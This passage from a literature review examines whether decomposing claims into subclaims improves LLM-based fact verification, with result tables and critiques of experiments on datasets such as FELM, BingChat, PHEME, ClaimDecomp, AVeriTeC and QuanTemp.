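| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
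| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. The largest losses came with FActScore's prompt, which splits claims most finely. It lowered MiniCheck's score by 8.9 points on WiCE and GPT-4o-mini's by 7.4 points on FELM. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones, as their formula for the trade-off would predict.

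The evidence that splitting hurts accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it helps. AlignScore's accuracy on whole claims was between 50% and 55% on every dataset, so splitting could hardly lower it. On BingChat, it accepted only one of the 208 supported answers. A verifier that rejects almost everything can improve merely because splitting makes it accept more.

AlignScore's gains also depended on which model split the claims. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama-3.1-8B to split them and describe the trends as similar. Splitting again helped MiniCheck in only 3 of 12 comparisons, but it now helped AlignScore in only 6 of 12, and on FELM it hurt AlignScore with all three prompts.

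The strength of the verifier also does not determine whether splitting helps on a given dataset. With the WiCE prompt, splitting raised AlignScore's performance on WiCE from 54.8% to 56.3% in this experiment, but in Tang and colleagues' test splitting lowered it from 66.0% to 63.9%. Tang and colleagues supplied the web pages that Wikipedia cites and required support for every subclaim, whereas Hu and colleagues searched for evidence and took the harmonic mean of the subclaim scores. Either difference could have reversed the result.

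Which verifier is stronger depends on the material. On whole inputs, MiniCheck did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on political claims and much worse on FELM. The score on whole claims is also used both to rank the verifiers and to calculate their gains, so a verifier that does badly on whole claims by chance will look weak and will also seem to gain more from splitting.

### When F1 rises and balanced accuracy doesn't

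On FELM, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 for identifying supported answers from 48.1 to about 68 with each of the three prompts, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 56% and 59%.

| MiniCheck on FELM | Accepted, of 99 supported answers | Accepted, of 85 unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 38 | 21 |
| Split with the WiCE prompt | 78 | 52 |

MiniCheck's acceptance rate rose by 40 percentage points for supported answers and by 36 for unsupported ones. F1 rose sharply because it depends heavily on how many supported answers are accepted and does not count correct rejections. In balanced accuracy, the two increases nearly cancelled out. A system that accepted all 184 answers would have an F1 of 70, higher than MiniCheck reached with any of the prompts, but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

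The way Hu and colleagues matched text to evidence may explain the shift. They scored each statement against every search result and kept the highest score, so MiniCheck could accept a whole answer only if a single result supported all of it. After splitting, different results could support different parts. This helps when the facts are scattered, but on FELM splitting let through almost as many false answers as true ones. A lower threshold for whole answers might have had the same effect without splitting. Comparing AUROC, the measure Kamoi and colleagues used, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

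The results were more extreme for BingChat's answers, which FActScore's prompt split into 58 subclaims on average. After splitting, MiniCheck accepted 87% of the supported answers, up from 23%, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 17%, down from 84%. Both verifiers did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 50.7% and 49.6%, although their F1 scores of 66 and 25 made MiniCheck look far better.

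In at least one case, though, splitting made the verifier worse at telling supported answers from unsupported ones. When GPT-4o-mini judged FELM answers split with FActScore's prompt, its F1 fell from 71.6 to 54.3 and its balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%.

### Longer and shorter inputs

Hu and colleagues' formula implies that splitting should help more when the input is complex. They tested this in three experiments that varied input length.

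They first lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that precede each one in its Wikipedia section. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on unsplit text dropped from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting had lowered its accuracy by 3 to 9 points on the original claims, but raised it by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the lengthened ones. The change from a loss to a gain fits the prediction, but the gains are tiny.

A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues kept each claim's original label, although nobody had checked whether the evidence supported the added sentences. Suppose a supported claim follows a sentence with a wrong date. The combined text is now partly false but is still labeled supported, so a verifier that rejects it because of the date is marked wrong. Unsupported claims don't have this problem, because the combined text is unsupported whatever sentences are added. Some of the drop to 55.5%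 may therefore come from wrong labels, and the experiment can't show how much.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o instead rewrote each segment of the FELM answers as two short claims, and Hu and colleagues labeled these using the original annotations and the annotators' comments. Splitting had changed MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.1 points on the whole answers, but it lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the short claims. This again fits the prediction. However, a language model had already split the "unsplit" claims once, so the test measures the effect of a second round of splitting.

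The third and most detailed experiment used BingChat, where annotators had labelled individual one-sentence claims in each answer. Hu and colleagues joined one to nine claims from the same answer, keeping them in order, and sampled 3,000 of these combinations. They told GPT-4o to split each combination into an exact number of subclaims, from two to nine. The table gives F1 for some of the results.

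| Claims in the input | Not split | 3 subclaims | 6 subclaims | 9 subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single claim made results worse, and splitting it into more pieces made them worse still. Inputs with five claims did best when split into three or four subclaims. For inputs with nine claims, F1 rose to 0.73 at six subclaims, then fell back to its starting value as the number of subclaims increased. For longer inputs, Hu and colleagues suggest using fewer subclaims than there are sentences.

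The pattern in the nine-claim row does not hold for inputs with eight claims, which did as well with nine subclaims as with three and did not return to the unsplit score. The combinations also overlap heavily, because all 3,000 come from 396 answers and only answers with at least nine labelled claims could supply the longest ones. The rise and fall in the nine-claim row could easily be partly noise.

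Comparisons between rows are harder to interpret, because the mix of labels changes with length. A combination counts as unsupported if any of its claims is refuted, so longer combinations are more often unsupported. If 90% of single claims were supported and the errors were spread independently, a system that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.95 on single claims but only 0.56 on combinations of nine. F1 would therefore fall with length even if long texts were no harder to judge. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem, though leniency can still raise F1, as it did on FELM.

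Length is also a poor measure of complexity. The short sentence "She resigned because of the scandal" makes a causal claim that is hard to split and may be hard to verify, whereas a long list of nine dates and birthplaces is simple. The BingChat combinations resemble such lists, because joining separately labelled sentences creates no new cause or comparison that the label depends on. Splitting them mostly means undoing the joins, which is about the easiest task a decomposer could have. The results may therefore overstate the benefit for long passages whose parts depend on one another.

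The harm to single claims may also be overstated, because a decomposer that must turn one sentence into nine subclaims has to repeat itself or invent trivial ones. Most systems don't set a number, so the model can stop earlier. Hu and colleagues' own prompts produced only two to four subclaims per political claim.

### Comparisons from 2026

The experiments so far use verifiers from 2024 or earlier. Several 2026 papers use newer models or methods but give little information about how splitting affects a strong verifier.

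*CREDENCE* compares fact-checking with and without splitting. Its verifier is Qwen3-8B, a small open model with extra training in entailment, and each claim gets the label that most of its subclaims receive. On all five datasets, this system was 1 to 22 points more accurate with *CREDENCE*'s way of splitting than with FActScore's. This gap between two ways of splitting suggests that a poor choice of decomposer could make splitting lower accuracy instead of raising it.

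The paper reports that splitting helped most on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Its explanation is that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a verifier that reads the whole claim may overlook the contradiction. But the majority rule would lead to the same mistake, because the supported parts outnumber the contradicted one. The gain on SciFact must have another source, or come from claims with a different balance of supported and contradicted parts.

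*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also compares decomposers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specially for splitting led to an F1 of 71.75%, while Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times larger and was only prompted, led to 71.07%. A larger decomposer therefore does not necessarily lead to better verdicts, but these figures don't compare splitting claims with leaving them whole. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests this and finds that the effect of splitting ranges from a gain of 6 points of F1 to a loss of nearly 7 points of macro F1, depending on the dataset and on whether each subclaim had its own evidence.

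The broadest test of newer models is FactArena, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, ran on sixteen models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These were among the strongest models of 2025. The benchmark starts from 400 claims that require several facts to verify. Each model goes through the same steps:

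1. It splits the claim into subclaims.
2. It receives the title and snippet of the top Google result for the whole claim, and lists the facts that bear on the claim.
3. It reads the claim, the subclaims and its list of facts together, and gives a verdict with a justification. The prompt tells it to reject the claim if any subclaim lacks support.

A panel of four models compared the outputs in pairs at each stage, and Lin and colleagues converted the results into chess-style ratings. Accuracy on the final verdict ranged from 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only outside evidence was a single search snippet, so these figures reflect the set-up more than what the models could do with a proper search.

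Every run in FactArena includes splitting, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models would have done better without it. Models with higher-rated subclaims were often no more accurate in their verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 had the second-highest rating for splitting but an accuracy of 55.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rating and an accuracy of 60.9%. However, the same model performs every step, so a weakness in judging evidence could hide the benefit of a good split.

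In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a faulty split still produced a verdict that was scored as correct. The claim was about the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel's awards and included a remark that his family had carried on his legacy. GPT-4o added a subclaim about whether family ties influence careers in sport, found no evidence for it, and rejected the claim. Nothing in the claim was about career choices, but the verdict counted as correct because the dataset also labelled the claim as refuted.

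### What a verifier's strength can predict

These papers predate the leading models of December 2026. Their results still support a limited prediction, consistent with the trade-off formula, that when claims are short and the right evidence is already at hand, splitting can improve a strong verifier's accuracy only slightly and could reduce it. GPT-4's average on Tang and colleagues' benchmark, which did not change with splitting, fits this prediction.

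A separate split may be even less necessary for models that reason before answering. On FELM, reasoning raised GPT-4's F1 on whole segments from 35.4 to 42.0, but its F1 was only 31.7 when it reasoned about subclaims. A model that reasons about the original sentence can check each part and still take into account how the parts fit together. This is one result from a 2023 model, but the explanation should apply at least as well to models that reason better.

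These results don't show that splitting will always harm a strong verifier, because Hu and colleagues varied the verifier but used GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B to split the claims. A current system could use a much better model for both jobs. That might reduce both the errors from splitting and the possible gain, so splitting could either help or hurt overall.

The length of the text also matters. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on unsplit text was 65.3% on the FELM answers and 54.6% on the much longer ones from Bing Chat, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. A stronger verifier can probably handle longer passages before its accuracy drops, so the length at which splitting starts to help should be greater. That length can't be estimated for a current model from the published tests.

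The search can also miss the right evidence, however strong the verifier is. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, splitting changed both the searches and the statements, so either change could have caused a gain or loss.

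## An experiment that fixes the evidence and the subclaim labels

One way to separate these causes is to fix the evidence in advance instead of searching for it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues did this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (February 2026). Their experiment controls two factors that they suspected had made earlier comparisons conflict, namely whether each subclaim had its own evidence and how reliable the subclaim verdicts were.

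### Rumours with hand-marked evidence

The claims are tweets about five news events of 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings plane crash. Journalists grouped such tweets into stories and, once the facts had emerged, labelled each story true, false or unverified (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015, *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*). Akhter and colleagues used the number of verbs and sentences to pick out complex tweets, which left 399 claims: 193 true, 81 false and 125 unverified.

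GPT-3.5 split the claims with FActScore's method. The researchers then checked by hand that each of the 1,169 subclaims was worth checking and made sense alone, so splitting errors should be rarer here than in an ordinary system.

The evidence is news that Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022) collected for *PHEMEPlus* by searching Google for each tweet. They accepted only pages indexed on or before the day of the tweet, which keeps out later articles that debunk the rumour. Akhter and colleagues describe the window as two days around each event.

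Three doctoral students marked the sentences that supported or contradicted each subclaim and labelled it true, false or unverified. They used "unverified" when the articles had no relevant evidence or contradicted each other. On the 300 subclaims that more than one student labelled, agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This corresponds to choosing the same label about 87% of the time.

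One tweet reported that a Germanwings jet with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf.

| Subclaim | Marked evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed. | A minister says there were no survivors of the crash | True |
| The jet was carrying 148 people. | There were 144 passengers and six crew | False |
| The crash occurred in southern France. | The plane came down in a remote part of southern France | True |
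| The jet was en route from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | A report gives the same route | True |

The claim as a whole still counts as true. Akhter and colleagues explain that it was probably a very early report and was right about everything except the number of people. A rule that requires support for every subclaim would reject it. The journalists labelled whole stories, so the claim labels do not depend on the subclaim labels, unlike in WiCE.

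### The conditions and their scores

Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from 2025 with 14 billion parameters, gave the verdict on each claim. It had to answer true or false, so the researchers dropped the unverified claims, which leaves 274. The model always saw the original claim, together with one of the following:

- **Whole claim:** all the evidence for the claim, and no subclaims.
- **Repeated evidence:** the subclaims, with all the evidence for the claim repeated after each one.
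- **Matched evidence:** the subclaims, each followed only by the passages that the students had marked for it.

When the prompt included subclaims, it could also give a label for each one, either the students' label, which the experiment treats as correct, or one that a model had predicted. The model then judged the claim using everything in the prompt, without a fixed rule for combining the subclaim labels. The table shows macro F1.

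| Evidence | No subclaim labels | Correct labels | Labels predicted by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.564 | – | – |
| Repeated | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 |
| Matched | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 |

For comparison, answering "true" every time would score about 0.41, and tossing a coin about 0.48. (The paper also gives balanced accuracy, but its text and table disagree on some of the changes.)

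With correct labels, checking subclaims against their own matched evidence scored 0.063 higher than checking the whole claim, and corrected about two errors for each one it introduced. Repeating the same evidence for every subclaim, also with correct labels, gained only 0.023, which was significant on one statistical test but not on another. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each subclaim has its own evidence and a reliable label.

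### How much the labels contributed

The scores fit that conclusion, but they give less support to the idea that the main obstacle is matching the evidence. With correct subclaim labels, matched evidence scored 0.040 higher than repeated evidence. Without labels, it scored 0.032 lower than repeated evidence and also lower than checking the whole claim, so matching the evidence was not enough to make splitting useful.

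The largest gain required correct labels, which a working fact-checker does not have. These labels also give away much of the answer, since a model told that every part of a claim is true hardly needs to read the evidence. Akhter and colleagues present this condition as an upper bound, but they did not test the labels without evidence, so it is unclear how much of the 0.627 came from the labels alone.

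The matched passages also reflect human judgement, because the students picked the fewest sentences that would justify each label. These passages are much cleaner than search results, so it is surprising that they did worse than the full evidence when the labels were missing. Akhter and colleagues suggest that the model combined the fragments poorly. Another possible reason is that the students labelled 34% of the subclaims unverified, in some cases because they found no relevant passage. Without the label, the model's input did not show that a person had looked for evidence and found none.

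The results for repeated evidence are harder to explain. Correct labels raised the score by only 0.006, as if the model made no use of them. If so, errors in the predicted labels should not have lowered the score, but with predicted labels it was 0.434, worse than random guessing.

Differences in the set-up may partly explain this result. The published prompt for matched evidence explains the three labels and shows where each one appears, while the prompt for repeated evidence does neither. Repeating the evidence also makes the input much longer, and the researchers cut off anything beyond about 41,000 tokens. Listing the subclaims and giving the evidence once could avoid that problem, but the experiment did not test this.

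The predicted labels also seem to have been tested on fewer claims. The paper's percentages imply a test set of about 55 true or false claims, only 16 of them false, so detecting one more false claim would raise recall on that class by six percentage points. The other scores come from all 274 claims, and the paper reports no whole-claim score for the smaller set. The 0.596 for matched evidence with predicted labels therefore does not show that splitting helped.

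The gap between 0.596 and 0.434 is more informative, because both scores come from the same claims and repeated runs varied by only about 0.04. It suggests that errors in the labels lower the score less when each subclaim is paired with the right passage, although a person had chosen those passages.

Once a system has its subclaims, the only conditions it can run without human help are the repeated-evidence ones, with either predicted labels or no labels. Leaving the labels out gave 0.581, about the same as using the whole claim. This makes sense because Qwen had predicted the labels from the same evidence it read again for the final verdict, so they added no new information and could carry over its earlier mistakes.

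Even with correct labels, the score was only 0.627, probably because the students had only the early news, whereas the journalists knew how each story had ended. About 20% of the claims were false, but only 8% of the subclaims were. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organisations posted unverified reports that gave rise to false rumours. Early coverage can therefore support a claim that later proves wrong, and no way of splitting the claim can correct for that.

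The 399 claims are also not fully independent, because they come from five events and tweets about the same story share its label. The significance tests treat each claim as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the gain is.

### Claims from fact-checkers and medical research

Akhter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two other datasets. Neither has human labels or marked passages for the subclaims, so they could compare only two setups, the whole claim and the subclaims with repeated evidence and no labels.

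| Dataset | Claims | Subclaims | Whole claim | Repeated evidence, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM-Fact | 1,181 | 2,326 | 0.755 | 0.688 |
| COVID-Fact | 163 | 447 | 0.737 | 0.725 |

In *MMM-Fact*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) collected statements from four fact-checking sites and the financial news site Nasdaq. Akhter and colleagues used the statements that had six to ten sources each. Splitting introduced about twenty errors for each one it corrected, the clearest evidence of harm in the study.

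The cause is less clear. Repeating the evidence does not always lower the score, since the same comparison on the Twitter rumours showed no loss (0.564 for the whole claim and 0.581 for repeated evidence without labels). The paper calls the MMM-Fact subclaims "noisy" and does not mention checking them by hand, so some may have omitted or changed part of the claim. The evidence could also favour reading the claim whole, because Xu and colleagues took it from sentences with links in the published articles, and some of these sentences may already give the fact-checker's conclusion.

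The prompts differ here too. The whole-claim prompt tells the model not to demand perfection and to accept a claim if its key parts have good support. The published prompts for split claims leave this out, which could make the model stricter.

On COVID-Fact the change was not significant, but 163 claims are too few to detect a small effect. There is also little reason to split these claims. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, took true claims from a forum about COVID-19 research and made false ones by automatically replacing a single word or expression, for example changing "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" to "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response". Each claim in Akhter and colleagues' test also had only one source, so there was no evidence to combine across sources.

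These datasets could not show whether matched evidence would have helped. In a later study, *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had a model copy out the evidence for each part that applied. On FEVER, a set of short claims based on Wikipedia, this lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the verdict against the full claim raised it to 78.7%.

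The fixed template caused most of this drop. When Dey and Collomosse split the claims into ordinary atomic subclaims instead, Gemma2-9B reached 93.3%. Qwen3-4B reached 87.2% with atomic subclaims, compared with 88.2% with the whole claim and 64.6% with the template. Both models are small. Each FEVER claim in the test also came with the one sentence needed to judge it, so matching could hardly improve the evidence.

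### When the subclaim verifier abstains

A subclaim verifier can also *abstain*, here by answering "unverified" instead of true or false. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's predicted labels with those of a graph neural network, a much smaller model they trained to combine the news articles with the Twitter conversation about the rumour. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for 240 test subclaims.

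| | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims labelled unverified | 38 | 84 |
| Subclaims labelled false | 58 | 13 |
| Correct "false" labels | 16 | 2 |
| Macro F1 on subclaims | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Macro F1 on claims, matched evidence | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Macro F1 on claims, repeated evidence | 0.434 | 0.442 |

The graph network was much worse at labelling subclaims, yet its labels led to almost the same scores on whole claims. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to abstention, which means labelling a subclaim "unverified". A wrong "false" label pushes the final verdict towards rejection, whereas an "unverified" label leaves the verdict to depend on the evidence. Qwen wrongly labelled 42 subclaims "false", while the graph network did so for only 11.

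But the graph network found only 2 of the 51 false subclaims implied by these figures, while Qwen found 16. False subclaims matter most to a fact-checker. The number 51 is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown of the test labels implies only about 21 false subclaims. The larger number would fit if each subclaim had taken its claim's label, but the paper does not state that it did.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of abstention, because the two models also differ in size, training and input. The graph network's score with matched evidence also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A cleaner test would change one model's least confident labels to "unverified". The benefit also depends on how the system combines the results. Qwen could use the evidence to override an "unverified" label, but a rule that requires support for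 every subclaim would treat the label the same as "false".

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested abstention more directly, by removing parts of a system for checking scientific claims one at a time, with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large as the models. It identifies abstention, rather than splitting, as the main way to limit errors. This is partly true by definition, since a system that declines the hard cases makes fewer errors on the rest.

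Abstaining is harmful when the evidence is sufficient. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 whole claims through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. In the version where evidence was easy to find, the system labeled 34 claims known to be true or false as "not enough information". The model had complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and automatic checks overturned its verdict on the other 18. In one case, the model reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

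A larger model is not necessarily better at judging when to abstain. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the same team gave models of different sizes identical evidence for 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 right. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

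Splitting also gives a verifier more occasions to abstain, and needless abstentions add up across subclaims just as wrong rejections do.

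## Political claims and human fact-checkers

The tweets in that experiment mostly reported events. Political claims are often harder to check because they mislead largely through what they imply. A politician can compare correct figures from different periods, or give a total where a rate would suggest a different conclusion. Every literal subclaim is then true, and a system that only combines the verdicts on the subclaims will accept the whole claim.

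Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, describe a claim in which Joe Biden cited statistics that were individually correct but came from different time intervals. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true".

Another of their examples is a Facebook post from January 2021 about Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. According to the post, she put $1.25 million into Tesla shares one day before Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. PolitiFact found that Pelosi had reported transactions in Tesla stock, but that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy to suggest insider trading. An annotator turned this finding into three questions:

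| Question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did Pelosi buy $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before the order? | Literal | Unknown |
| Does the order require all federal vehicles to be electric? | Literal | Unknown |
| Were the purchases improper insider trading? | Implied | No |

"Unknown" means that PolitiFact's summary did not settle the question. Even if the answer to both literal questions had been yes, the post would still mislead readers if Pelosi had no inside information. But the post does not entail that she had any, so a decomposer that follows the entailment condition would leave out the third question. Including it requires guessing what the speaker wanted people to believe, and a wrong guess could make the system reject a claim because of something the speaker never suggested.

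### Questions written from finished fact-checks

Chen and colleagues collected such questions in ClaimDecomp, a dataset of 1,200 PolitiFact claims with more than three verbs each. They hired eight freelancers with experience in literature or politics. For each claim, two of them separately read the paragraph in which PolitiFact justifies its rating and wrote yes-no questions that the paragraph answers. This produced 6,555 questions. In a sample of 50 claims, 18% of one annotator's questions had no equivalent in the other's set.

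A sample of 100 claims had about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. Of the implied questions, 39% required knowledge of the subject, such as whether an election result can cause a stock market crash. Another 38% required background, such as knowing that a remark about mail-in ballots belongs to a debate about fraud. The Pelosi question is one of the 17% that spelled out what the speaker was hinting at. The remaining 7% tested a statistic, for instance by asking whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate.

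Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model to write the questions. They gave it the number of questions to write and, for 50 claims, judged by hand how many of the annotators' questions it had recovered.

| What the model read | Literal questions recovered | Implied questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, its speaker, date and venue | 74% | 18% |
| The same, plus PolitiFact's justification | 95% | 50% |

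A current model encodes far more information about politics than T5 and would probably recover more of the implied questions. It would still have to identify which of many possible implications matters.

The answers predicted PolitiFact's verdict only roughly. Chen and colleagues mapped the share of "yes" answers onto the site's six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true". Even with the annotators' own answers, this method matched the exact rating about 29% of the time, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common rating. On average, its predictions were about one step off. When one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions, the share of exact matches rose to 45%.

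The method also weights all questions equally. One claim listed how the stock market moved after three presidents were elected and suggested that Wall Street was reacting to the winner. Two answers were "yes" and two were "no", which gives "half-true", but PolitiFact chose the lower rating "barely true". PolitiFact presumably gave more weight to the suggestion about cause than to the individual figures.

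A more basic objection is that a system checking a new claim has no fact-checker's justification to read. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* points out that ClaimDecomp's annotators worked backward from a finished fact-check, and calls it more realistic to split claims without knowing the evidence. The drop from 50% to 18% in the table shows how much this matters for implied questions.

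Chen and colleagues also tested whether splitting a claim into questions helps find evidence, using four methods of picking out the relevant paragraphs of a PolitiFact article. Searching with the annotators' questions instead of the whole claim improved results for three of the methods. Searching with the model's questions improved results for two and worsened them for the other two.

### Searching before a fact-check exists

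A follow-up tested the more realistic situation. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, built a system that checks ClaimDecomp's claims against the open web:

1. A GPT-3.5 model writes ten yes-no questions about the claim.
2. The system searches Bing with each question and keeps up to ten pages.
3. It selects the four documents with the most relevant passages.
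4. The GPT-3.5 model summarises each document with respect to the claim.
5. A smaller model, trained on ClaimDecomp, reads the claim and the summaries and picks one of the six ratings.

The system ignored pages published after the claim and pages from fact-checking sites. To measure the effect of these restrictions, Chen and colleagues also ran the system without one or both of them, but always excluded PolitiFact. The table gives results for 200 test claims.

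| Evidence | Exact rating | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.0% |
| Earlier pages only, no fact-checking sites | 33.0% | 74.5% |
| Earlier pages only | 33.5% | 72.0% |
| Pages from any date, no fact-checking sites | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Pages from any date and site | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| PolitiFact's justification | 57.5% | 93.0% |

Unrestricted search raised accuracy by 23.5 percentage points over using no evidence, but search with both restrictions raised it by only 7.5 points, about a third as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that web search works largely because it finds fact-checks published after the claim. Blocking fact-checking sites alone doesn't fully prevent this, because other outlets repeat their findings. For a claim that San Francisco's plastic bag ban had caused a spike in illness, the search returned a newspaper article from a month later that cited PolitiFact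 and rated the claim "Mostly False".

Splitting seemed to help the restricted search. When the system searched with the original claim instead of the ten questions, its accuracy was 24.5%, slightly lower than with no evidence. However, ten searches can return up to ten times as many pages as one, so some of the gain may come from searching more. With the questions people wrote for ClaimDecomp, accuracy was 27.5%, lower than with the model's questions, perhaps because people wrote only about three per claim.

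The evidence was usually incomplete. Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer 161 of ClaimDecomp's questions about 50 claims, using only the system's summaries. The crowdworkers could answer 43% of the questions fully and 21% partly. Of the 50 claims, 36 had at least one question they couldn't answer. In some cases, a fact-checker would have had to contact someone to get the information.

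One claim was that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. All four summaries gave death rates, although the claim was about totals. The rates also ranged from 3.96 to 19.4 per 100,000 people because they covered different groups and kinds of death. The system answered "half-true", one step closer to true than PolitiFact's rating.

Asking better questions can improve the search. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had annotators break each fact-check into questions, with answers from pages published before the claim. In 20 cases the researchers examined, searching Google with the claim and a model's questions found useful evidence for nine, while the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. But these annotators, like ClaimDecomp's, had read the finished fact-check, so the same objection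 applies.

Retrieval was still a problem in 2026. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues found that lower accuracy on AVeriTeC was associated with failure to retrieve the pages the annotators had cited. A current model that searches repeatedly could do better than the 2023 system, but no model can retrieve evidence not yet published. Rerunning the ClaimDecomp test on a current model would be misleading because its training data may include PolitiFact's articles.

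### Claims whose parts point to different verdicts

AVeriTeC labels a claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" when sources disagree about it, or when it is technically true but misleads by leaving out important context. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) gives the example "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years."

Schlichtkrull and colleagues first tried a simple aggregation rule. A small model classified each question and answer as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, and the rule labelled a claim as conflicting if it had both supporting and refuting answers. Even with the annotators' answers, the F1 for conflicting claims was only 0.15, against 0.74 for refuted claims. Only 10% of the claims that the rule labelled as conflicting were labelled correctly. The model often classified an answer that merely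 added context as a refutation, and one such mistake is enough to make the rule label a supported claim as conflicting.

Newer models have the opposite problem and rarely use the label. Pavlíček and colleagues switched off reasoning in four open models and gave them the annotators' answers mixed with unrelated ones. A 9-billion-parameter model got seven of 45 conflicting claims right, and the other three, with 27 to 31 billion parameters, got one, one and none. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also finds that models underuse the label when their instructions allow it. On AVeriTeC, Mistral Small 4 was the least prone to this error, but it was also the least accurate on claims that were simply supported or refuted.

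Part of the difficulty is that the "conflicting" label combines two separate decisions, according to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), which reports an F1 below 0.18 on this label for every model it tested. In one example, annotators labelled a claim conflicting although the evidence presented only one side. A system can do badly on this label and still have high overall accuracy, because the label applies to only 7.6% of AVeriTeC's development set. HerO, one of the systems compared in *ClaimCheck* (2025), reached 75.2% accuracy on that set, where always answering "refuted" would score 61%.

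In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, Chungkham (2025) tested whether splitting helps with such claims. The thesis used QuanTemp, a dataset of claims containing numbers, which sorts fact-checkers' ratings into true, false and conflicting. "Conflicting" includes ratings such as "partly true" and "missing context". GPT-3.5 wrote yes-no questions about each claim, and the verifier received the claim, the questions and the evidence together. The questions also served as search queries, so splitting changed the evidence too. Llama 3.1 8B received ten pieces of evidence per claim, and the other models received five. The table gives F1 scores without and with splitting.

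| Verifier | True | False | Conflicting | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2 → 31.7 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 30.6 → 38.8 | 46.2 → 45.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 → 41.9 | 72.6 → 71.9 | 3.2 → 25.4 | 39.1 → 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.8 → 60.2 | 28.8 → 29.3 | 42.3 → 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on QuanTemp | 43.3 → 37.0 | 79.2 → 79.7 | 31.4 → 40.0 | 51.3 → 52.3 |

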